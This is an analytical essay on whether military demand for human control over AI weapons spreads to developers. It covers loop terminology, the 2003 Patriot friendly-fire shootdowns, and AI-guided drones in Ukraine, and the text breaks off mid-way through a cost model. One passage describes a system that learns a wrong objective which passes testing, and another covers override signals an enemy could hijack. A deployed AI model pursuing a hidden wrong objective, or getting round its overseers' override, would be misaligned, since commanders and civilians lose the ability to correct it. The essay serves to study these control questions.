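# State and Military Demand for Human Control over AI, and Whether It Spreads to Other Developers

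## What is human control over an AI system, and who demands it?

Human control over an AI system is people's power to direct the system, see what it is doing, and correct or stop it. Armed forces want this power over their weapons, and increasingly over the software that helps them plan operations and choose targets. Diplomats have argued about it at the United Nations for well over a decade, mostly in talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. The companies that build AI have their own views on who may use it and for what.

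Some people expect military demand for controllable AI to have effects far outside the military. They reason that armed forces will not field what they cannot command, so their suppliers will have to learn to build AI that people can control, first in weapons and then more widely. Rosenblatt (2025) makes a similar argument in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the objectives people intend. Rosenblatt, whose firm AE Studio does such work and would gain from more spending on it, compares it to precision guidance, which sustained military research turned from million-dollar prototypes into affordable components. He proposes that governments favour firms with the best alignment methods when they award contracts. But he rests his case more on performance than on command. Foreign air forces bought the F-16 fighter because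 it flew and fought well, whatever they thought of its designers' theories, and he thinks developers will adopt alignment methods because aligned models work better. Military demand would then help these methods spread, but their spread would depend on buyers' demands only if he is wrong about performance.

The expectation is a chain of four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. States want human control over the AI they use.
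2. They go on wanting it under military pressure, when the enemy is faster or jams their radios.
3. Their requirements reach developers who sell mainly to other customers or work in other countries.
4. The control they require covers the failures that matter, including those of AI much more capable than today's.

An army could sincerely want control and still give it up in a war, and a requirement could spread around the world and still miss the dangerous failures. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contains evidence on both sides. It argues that as models grow more capable, lack of trust may replace lack of ability as the main limit on military adoption, which is roughly what the optimists' argument requires. It also quotes the statement in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving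 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Where the person stands

An army might send a small drone with a camera, vehicle-recognition software and a warhead to find and strike enemy vehicles along a stretch of road. With a human *in the loop*, the drone finds a truck, sends back a picture, and strikes only if a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the drone picks the truck and attacks by itself while a person watches and can call off the strike. With a human *out of the loop* (some writers say "off"), the drone strikes whatever its software classes as an enemy vehicle, and no person can intervene in time, perhaps because the enemy has jammed the radio link.

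DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US Department of Defense should stop using these terms, partly because a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop, watching, if it covers only managing speed and distance. Similarly, in the drone example, the officer who chose the road and the hour is in the loop if it begins with mission planning, but out of it if it begins at launch.

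The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon by who selects the targets it engages after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one column of trucks and sends the drone after it, but autonomous if its task is to hit any truck of a certain make on that road. The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if an operator can step in and end the attack before unacceptable damage occurs.

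Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous with in the loop and operator-supervised with on the loop. The match is imprecise because the semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" munitions, so it can include a drone that nobody can recall after launch, while an autonomous drone may have an abort button. Delay also weakens the connection between a person's decision and the strike. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, and how far the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

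Whether a person is in or on the loop is often the user's choice rather than a property of the machine. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly run the whole mission by itself. Yet an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. An army that has chosen this restriction can also drop it. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

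Human override is a person's power to stop, correct or countermand an AI system while it is operating. An operator on the loop has a *standing override*, a power to stop the system when needed without approving every action. How useful it is depends on how much time the operator has, a point Human Rights Watch (2025) made about kill switches in a statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. If a drone's dive at a truck lasts four seconds, the operator has four seconds to stop it, less the time it takes to see that the truck is an ambulance. The peace research group Project Ploughshares, in *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, asks whether control means anything when one person supervises a fleet of drones and cannot intervene in real time. Even an operator with enough time may not use it well. CCW GGE (2019), a working paper from the UN talks, warns of automation bias (people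 trust the machine's output too readily), of operators who lose track of the situation, and of a "moral buffer" between the person and the act.

### How much control is enough

The American standard is *appropriate levels of human judgment* over the use of force. Weapon designers must enable commanders and operators to exercise such judgment, but no one has defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level changes with the setting. The Pentagon kept the phrase when it rewrote its directive in 2023, and CNAS (2023) called it central to the American position at the UN. For the drone, the standard might let a commander make all the judgments before launch if the road runs through empty country behind enemy lines, but require a person to approve each strike if the road is full of refugees. An army can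 work with such a standard, but outsiders will struggle to show that anyone has broken it.

*Meaningful human control* is the stricter competing standard. Wood (2026) traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who in 2013 asked the British government to define such control over individual attacks. Other campaigners adopted it, including Human Rights Watch (2021), which wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to forbid the use of any others without meaningful human control. The phrase has never had an agreed definition. UN negotiators now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood thinks is probably because some states found the older wording too political.

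The dispute is largely about whether people can exercise control before an attack. Human Rights Watch argues that they should exercise it at the time of the attack, because the law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and someone has to weigh that harm under the conditions at that moment. The drone with the jammed radio would fail this test. Wood replies that versions of the standard that require a person to be present throughout amount to bans. People control a thermostat by setting it, he says, and a commander can control a drone by limiting where, when and against what it operates. On his account, the jammed drone could pass if those limits were tight enough.

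The two positions are closer than they sound, since Human Rights Watch also thinks that limits set in advance lose value gradually, the further ahead someone sets them. Such limits are more useful for a drone that spends ten minutes over a road scouts have just checked than for one that circles for six hours while the traffic below changes. In the six-hour case, Human Rights Watch seems to have the stronger argument.

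Both standards were developed for weapons. Two newer terms, from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), an order on AI in American national security, apply to AI of any kind. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. A controllable drone reports what it is doing and what it has hit, and its users can call it off, ground it or repair it. The definition sets no deadline for corrective action, so on a generous reading a drone that nobody can recall in flight would still qualify, provided its users study each mission and fix the faults before the next one. A steerable drone is one whose makers or users can train it to target troop carriers and leave ambulances alone. A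 system can have either quality without the other. A drone might reliably avoid ambulances but be impossible to recall, or it might have an excellent abort button but a way of identifying enemy vehicles that nobody knows how to change.

Steerability bears most directly on the fourth claim in the chain. A system that has learned the wrong objective can look correct in testing, because the wrong objective and the right one produce the same behaviour in the test conditions. An abort button then helps only if the operator notices the error. CNAS describes an agent trained to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of each obstacle course. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. CNAS adds that if a targeting system has learned such an error, making it more capable may only make it better at finding the wrong targets.

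### Who holds the control

Three parties may control the drone. The operator has the abort button. The state's chain of command, the line of people who pass lawful authority down to the operator, decides where drones fly and under what rules, and can ground them all. The developer trained the recognition software, knows its weak points better than anyone, and may be able to alter it or switch it off remotely.

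A requirement that strengthens one party's control may weaken another's. If a developer discovered that its software confuses school buses with troop carriers, the quickest remedy would be to switch the software off remotely, but a general in the middle of a battle would see a private company disarming his unit. The White House wants no company to be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out in February 2026 over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons. There is a similar tension inside the army. If headquarters can overrule the operator, the operator cannot be sure that an abort will hold. If it cannot, headquarters cannot be sure that a strike it has ordered will happen.

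A state can take control from the developer by using models that it can change itself. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends this, and its options include open-weight models for defence, whose trained parameters users can download and modify. Defense One (2026) reports a trend from the big companies' models towards smaller custom ones that give users more control, such as WarClaw, a tool that the start-up EdgeRunner AI built for military tasks. However, if a developer has no access to the army's copy of a model, it cannot repair that copy any more than it can disable it.

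An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point places control mainly with whoever designs the system, because a person deciding in real time cannot reliably make up for bad design. This argument has considerable merit. The engineer who sets how sure a drone's software must be before it labels a shape as a vehicle influences every strike the drone makes, and that engineer may work for the army or for the developer. So "a human must be in control" doesn't specify which human, and a campaigner and a general can both support it while wanting quite different things.

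### How a requirement might travel

How far a military requirement can reach depends partly on which part of the product it applies to. A rule about the drone's abort button need not affect anything else the supplier sells. A requirement on a general-purpose model could reach further. Such a model is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to do many kinds of task, whereas the drone's software does only one. The same model can draft letters in an insurance office and summarise intelligence reports in a headquarters, because each customer supplies its own instructions and documents and the underlying model can stay the same.

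If a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) changes the model itself to satisfy an army, the insurer may get the change too. The third claim in the chain depends heavily on this possibility. Critics of this sharing include Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who argues that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models made for military purposes.

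*Diffusion* means that one actor adopts a requirement because another has adopted or imposed it. *Convergence* means that separate actors adopt similar requirements for their own reasons. Either can produce similar rules in two countries, so similarity alone does not show that a rule has spread. If a French drone maker adds an abort link to win an American contract, that is diffusion. It would be convergence if the company added the link because the French army, for its own reasons, asked for it.

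France had its own reasons for demanding human control over weapons. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons because they would break the chain of command and conflict with both a French constitutional principle and French military ethics. France (2024) then told the UN that weapons wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command should be distinguished from partially autonomous weapons. The White House also wants to protect the chain of command, but this similarity is not evidence that France took the idea from the United States.

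One way to tell diffusion from convergence is to imagine that the first state drops its rule. If the rule had spread by diffusion, the other states would have less reason to keep it, and the drone maker might well drop the link to save money. If the states had converged on the rule, they would probably keep it. The F-16 doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because foreign buyers wanted the aircraft and got its design with it. A control feature could spread the same way, inside a product that people buy for other reasons.

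## Why would governments and armed forces want AI they can override?

A state with its own reasons to want an override will ask for one whether or not any other state does, and there are at least six such reasons. A government wants its forces to obey it, to avoid shooting their own side, to stay out of wars it has not chosen, and to have commanders who answer for what they do. Its leaders may also fear their own army, and they don't want an enemy to take over their machines. Several of these reasons require much less control than having a person approve every strike.

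### Obedience

Governments had trouble controlling armed agents long before AI. In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the basic puzzle as how to reconcile a strong military with civilian control. His *Armed Servants* (2005) applies a model from economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who may want something different. The government is the principal and the military is the agent. On this account, officers decide whether to obey by weighing the chance that civilians will catch and punish them if they misbehave. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the agent either "works", doing what the principal wants, or "shirks". The principal decides how closely to monitor, and monitors less when monitoring is more burdensome, which makes shirking harder to detect and so more tempting. *Principled Agents* (2017)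 adds the culture of the armed services to the theory.

Much of this doesn't work when the agent is a drone's software, which has no career to lose through punishment and no regimental culture to shape its behavior. The state still has monitoring, the software's design, and the power to step in. Monitoring may get easier, since a drone can record everything its camera captures. The software also doesn't shirk in the ordinary sense. Officers may hold back from an attack because they think it foolish, but when a drone hits an ambulance, its software has usually misidentified the target.

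Walton College's *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility* nevertheless applies the theory to military supply under attack, treating the Army as the principal and autonomous platforms as agents whose decisions it can't fully monitor in real time. This seems right about monitoring but less convincing about incentives, because the incentives belong to the people who built the software, and the state can punish them by withholding money.

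An override is more valuable for software than for soldiers because a bad officer affects one unit, while a software fault is present in every drone that runs the same version. Being able to ground all those drones at once therefore matters a great deal. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs the Pentagon to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", AP reported.

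### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for step-by-step human control. After crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it.

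On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi missiles when a British Tornado jet began its descent towards a nearby base. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the inquiry's finding that the Patriot computer had very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and that the descending Tornado met them. The crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the men on board, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay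 through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British account. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of under ten seconds. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

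In the British account, a person decided to fire, but nearly everything that person knew came from the machine. Such information could be poor. According to *60 Minutes* material in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a television reporter embedded with another Patriot battery saw the system show operators incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist and label friendly aircraft as missiles.

After the Tornado incident, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. A battalion officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but the first launcher to become ready fired immediately. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Commanders had in effect improvised an override, but the officer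 who controlled it either did not know how it worked or forgot under pressure.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The board recommended "more operator involvement and control", with new software, displays and training to support it. In an unclassified extract that Hawley quotes, it called more bluntly for a move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy.

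This is good evidence that armed forces want control. The same board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage. Automation contributed to that success.

### Always and never

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, reacted to the second shootdown by forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but there is often no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. Hawley says the decision in essence took Patriot "out of the fight". Fortunately, there were no more missiles to shoot at.

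Nuclear planners have long faced the same trade-off, which Feaver called the *always/never* dilemma. According to War on the Rocks, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought that American nuclear commands had "been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, civilian control, which can make the first two harder to reconcile.

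The problem is clearest in pre-delegation, where a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower did this in 1957, for cases in which he was dead or there was no time to reach him. A commander who must be able to fire after Washington is destroyed cannot depend on a code from Washington, so he needs to hold everything required to launch. He could then also launch without permission. As Feaver and Geers point out, pre-delegation serves "always" but weakens "never" and civilian control.

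An override for military AI lets someone stop a mistaken attack, but it can also prevent a correct one. The operator may hesitate, or abort a strike that should have gone ahead. A drone that needs its operator's approval to attack cannot do so once it loses contact, and an enemy who can forge the abort signal can stop its attacks.

How much of "always" an army should give up depends on the war it expects to fight. Suppose that a human check on Patriot would prevent nine in ten mistaken shots but let one in ten enemy missiles through. In a war with two mistaken shots and nine enemy missiles, the check would save about two aircraft and let about one missile through. If there were 200 missiles instead, it would still save about two aircraft but let 20 missiles through. A general who expected the second war could reasonably refuse the check. Speed and jamming also push armies away from human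 checks.

### Wars the government did not choose

A government may want to stop an attack that is lawful, well aimed and sensible from the local commander's point of view. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, head of the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. That might have saved his bombers, but it would also have started a nuclear war. Feaver and Geers note that officers may want to fire to protect their forces, while civilians might prefer to absorb the loss to keep the conflict from growing. Eisenhower took the civilian side when officials discussed nuclear air defence in 1958, saying that war is a political act and "we must expect the civil authorities to seek control". Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they delegate nuclear use to lower-level commanders early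 in a crisis.

Letting software fire by itself is also delegation. If two navies both allowed their patrol drones to return fire automatically, one mistaken shot could become a battle before either government heard of it. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, warn of unintended engagements and unpredictable escalation, which would leave diplomats less time to settle a crisis. The mechanism is plausible, though the nuclear evidence for it concerns human commanders. Who holds the override also matters, because an operator who sees the same threat the drone detected may well let it fire. The government therefore needs a way to stop both the operator and the drone.

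### Someone to answer for it

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, gave the legal reason at a conference in May 2026. He said that whoever decides to use lethal force must be confident that it will stay within the law of armed conflict, and that machines "can't be held accountable". He promised that there would "always be a human in the loop", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026).

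Bradley probably means something looser than human approval of every strike. AP reported that he told the same conference he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, so long as people are confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it". A month earlier he had described adding AI and autonomy across his command, according to the headline of Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026). These statements are consistent if keeping a human in the loop can mean that a human decides to send the weapon. In all of them, he insists on predictable force and a person who answers for it.

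Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that machines should inform decisions to fire in close ground combat but never make them. He draws on his experience leading an Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, and he authorised them to fire. They had the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

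The story weakens the case for human control on grounds of accuracy, since a well-informed human got it wrong and Ramos concedes that AI might have flagged the contradictions. It better supports the case on grounds of accountability, because it was clear who had made the decision. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced, because weapons from long-range artillery onwards have increasingly distanced those who use force from its consequences. If so, a commander might answer for a drone much as he answers for a shell, without approving each strike.

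An override also determines who gets blamed. After the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. So a state may want an officer to be responsible for aborting missiles more than any particular officer wants that responsibility.

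### Plotters and enemies

*How to Kill a Military Career* says every society has to control "the people who have the guns" and lists coups among the main concerns of scholars in the field. A ruler who fears a coup has a strong reason to want an override, and to want nobody else to have one. Soldiers may refuse to attack their own government, but drones might obey anyone with the right codes, including a ruler who wants to seize more power. This motive could be stronger where the army answers to a ruling party, as in China, than in the United States.

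Such a ruler may accept a weaker army if it is less of a threat to him. *The Agency Cost of Staying Safe*, a personal newsletter, describes Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire, which spent about a quarter of its budget on the armed forces. When rebels advanced in late 1996, the soldiers looted civilians, threw away their uniforms and ran. The newsletter argues that the regime's survival had replaced readiness for war as the army's priority. One newsletter about a pre-AI army is weak evidence, but the logic is sound, and it suggests that some regimes would give up more military strength for an override than concern about accidents could justify. That override would be designed to protect the ruler and would not necessarily protect civilians.

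The last reason is that an enemy might take over a system. Most evidence that states care about this comes from outside AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) criticised a new American threat to consider using nuclear weapons in response to a nonnuclear attack on American nuclear command and control or warning systems. Project Ploughshares asks how anyone can keep AI agents aligned with human intent under adversarial interference. An override helps only if it works by a route the enemy does not control. If the abort signal travels over the same radio link as the hijacker's commands, the hijacker could take over the override too. A drone could shut itself down whenever it lost trusted contact, but then an enemy could defeat it just by jamming its communications.

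### Approval or a standing override

Four of these reasons mainly require a standing override. A president who wants obedience wants to be able to ground the fleet, but doesn't want to approve each truck it attacks. Much the same is true of a frightened ruler or a general worried about hijacking, as long as the right person controls the override. For escalation, it makes sense to require approval for the few acts that could start or widen a war, such as a first shot at another state's forces, while limits with a standing override are enough for the rest.

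The case for having a person approve each action is strongest where friendly targets are common, enemies are rare and there is time to look, as in Kuwait in 2003. But the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado there did approve the shot, so approval does little good unless the person has information the machine lacks. Legal responsibility requires approval of each action only on a strict reading like Ramos's.

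Armies often let human soldiers fire without asking permission for each shot. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* describes weapons control status, a posture that a commander sets for a unit according to its mission, threat and environment. Under "weapons free", the unit may engage any target it has not positively identified as friendly. The article proposes applying this to autonomous weapons. The analogy is useful, but "weapons free" would permit firing on a friendly aircraft that nobody had positively identified as friendly, such as the RAF Tornado that a US Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

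### Does the interest produce the behaviour?

The US Army had an obvious interest in not shooting down friendly aircraft, but it did little about the problem before 2003. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on automatic mode, but it had no effect. Operational tests showed that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that software upgrades never fully fixed the problem and that information about it never reached the training courses. Exercises had also repeatedly exposed failures in the electronic identification of friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

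Too little money tends to go to fixing failures that are rare, hidden or harmful mainly to others, and Patriot's were to some degree all three. The 1991 war had produced stories of near misses but no shootdowns, which the Army took as a success. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003, so a tiny failure rate could kill people in a large war after years of doing no harm. Crews did not know how often the software was wrong. The airmen killed were from the Royal Air Force and the US Navy, while the Army ran the batteries and trained the crews.

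The Pentagon had required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly 20 years, but this did not solve the problem. Nobody clearly defined the phrase, and according to Hawley, officials would declare the requirement met even if human control meant little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

In response to the shootdowns, the Air Force restricted Patriot almost at once, and the Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer. The expensive changes, to software and training, came more slowly. In 2006, when the Army tested software meant to correct the faults of 2003, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent", and the request to release the software to units mostly left out the human problems. In 2017 Hawley still considered crew training too short.

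This record suggests that armed forces demand control most strongly after a visible disaster. They also seem to prefer cheap measures, such as a new rule or an extra authorisation, to skilled operators with an independent view of the battlefield, who cost much more. For a developer who wants to know what control the military will pay for, training budgets and test results are therefore better evidence than admirals' speeches.

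## What leads armed forces to loosen human control?

Human control has greater drawbacks in war than in peace. While an operator studies a picture, the target may get away, the radio may fail, or another twenty drones may need attention. An army that values control may loosen it for these reasons, or because it expects a rival to automate first. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

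### Speed

Waiting for a human to approve a strike matters little when the target is a parked truck, but a truck driving at 80 kilometres an hour covers about 220 metres in ten seconds, which may be enough to reach the trees. Delay is a much bigger problem against ballistic missiles, which is why American Patriot crews came to rely on automatic fire.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian companies that make and sell AI-guided drones, argues in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that a defender who kept AI out of decisions would lose to an attacker who didn't, because AI systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". His comparison is somewhat unfair. Microseconds are the time a computation takes, while hours and days sound like the time a request takes to pass through several headquarters. An army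 can cut most of that delay and still keep one operator in the decision, so the relevant delay is the few seconds that operator adds.

Ukraine's defence against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at its cities, suggests how small the human role can become. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a deputy defence minister said that no fully automated interceptor existed yet, though some devices had parts of one. By June 2026, according to the defence minister, Ukraine had shot down a Shahed with an interceptor that automated 95 per cent of the process between launch and impact. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reported that the operator's part was a single click. The need for speed led Ukraine to automate nearly everything but leave the decision to a person. A click takes little time, but it is a weak safeguard if the operator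 has no time to look first.

### Jammed radio links

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video from the drone. Jammers disrupt the link with radio noise, and a drone that loses the link close to its target usually misses. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

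Automatic terminal guidance deals with this by having a computer on the drone control the last part of the flight. Russia and Ukraine have both worked increasingly on the machine vision this requires since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*. The software stores an image of the target and tracks the target even if it moves. NPR watched one of Azhnyuk's companies, The Fourth Law, test this on its Lupynis drone. The pilot flew by hand and selected a target, an old car that an employee was driving down a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software can take over for the last 500 metres, so jamming in that stretch no longer saves the target.

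How much autonomous navigation helps is uncertain, because the estimates start from different baselines. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Its 2025 paper, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, gives success rates of about 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it, so that one or two drones could often do the work of eight or nine. The paper also describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only the smaller gains those ranges imply, since going from 20 to 70 per cent is a 3.5-fold gain but going from 10 to 80 is eightfold. If the manual rate was 30–50 per cent, the gain is closer to twofold. Azhnyuk claims a gain of two to four times for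 10 per cent more money, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning*.

None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, but even the low estimate is a strong reason to buy the software. Software that doubles the hit rate and adds 10 per cent to the price of a drone cuts the cost of each hit by 45 per cent. The Fourth Law sells a navigation module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

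Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown quickly. It began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Trench Art reports that AI guidance reached FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that the number of successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no absolute number (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). One of the few large counts comes from a defence source, who told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

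The ministry also ran a trial of seven manufacturers' systems. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Six of the seven teams passed by scoring two hits in at most three attempts. A drone that hits 75 per cent of the time would pass such a test about 84 per cent of the time, so the result fits CSIS's range, though seven teams are too few to support a stronger conclusion. The result also suggests that the technology has improved since a Ukrainian pilot complained to Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles.

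The published criteria covered only half of the always/never problem. They rewarded a drone for hitting the right vehicle but did not test whether it would avoid a wrong one, such as an ambulance.

### What the pilot gives up

With terminal guidance like that of the Lupynis, a pilot still approves each attack, but does so early, while the radio works. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a bus pulls in front of the target during those seconds and jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the strike.

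Longer flights also weaken human approval of strikes. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives the ministry's account of drones that navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, and that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. The Hornet, which has a range of more than 200 kilometres, appears to leave more to AI. A Janes weapons expert says in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards "a rough target area" and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them.

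A weapon that strikes without anyone confirming the particular target is an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. CSIS found none on the battlefield in 2025, and The Decoder repeated that finding in April 2026, but the Hornet reports suggest that it may now be out of date. The defence ministry maintains that a human still makes the decision to strike. That could be true of Hornets if an operator confirms targets whenever the link allows, or if "the decision to strike" means the decision to launch. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks operators will remain necessary for some time, and warns that an error during a 200-kilometre solo flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

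Armies can also counter jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without a radio signal that could be jammed. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry had concentrated on AI for the last stretch of the flight, while Russia scaled up fibre optics, which he said worked far better.

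Jamming doesn't always push armies towards autonomy, because they can control drones through a cable instead. The cable lets the pilot approve a strike and abort it, and soldiers adopted it in large numbers because it hit targets. But armies are unlikely to use a cable for a Hornet flying 200 kilometres. At that distance, an army that cannot keep a radio or satellite link open must either use an autonomous drone or go without one.

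### More machines than operators

Suppose one operator has 20 drones in the air, and each finds a possible target every five minutes, producing 240 requests for approval an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds to review properly, the operator can handle only 120. The army can let requests queue and lose targets, or limit each review to 15 seconds and let more mistakes through. It could also add a second operator, but it may have bought the drones because it was short of people.

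Ukraine has far fewer people to draw on than Russia. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces aim to remove soldiers from direct combat and, in the long run, want to limit human input to engagement decisions. Autonomy also reduces the skill each operator needs. Soldiers can learn to use systems with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas piloting by hand once took extensive flight hours.

There is still little evidence that the number of drones alone has led armed forces to remove people from decisions. Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 110 a day, which a modest staff could supervise if the links worked. Swarms, in which drones communicate and divide up tasks among themselves, were still limited to small experiments when CSIS wrote. If swarms succeed, the queue in the example will get much longer.

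### When is approval worth its cost?

A simple model helps to compare these pressures. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Requiring a person to review each action is worth the cost if

a × p × c × C > L

where:

- a is the chance that the link to the operator works
- p is the share of the system's proposed actions that are wrong
- c is the share of those wrong actions that the operator catches
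- C is the cost of one wrong action
- L is the average loss per action from the delay, including time wasted waiting for a dead link

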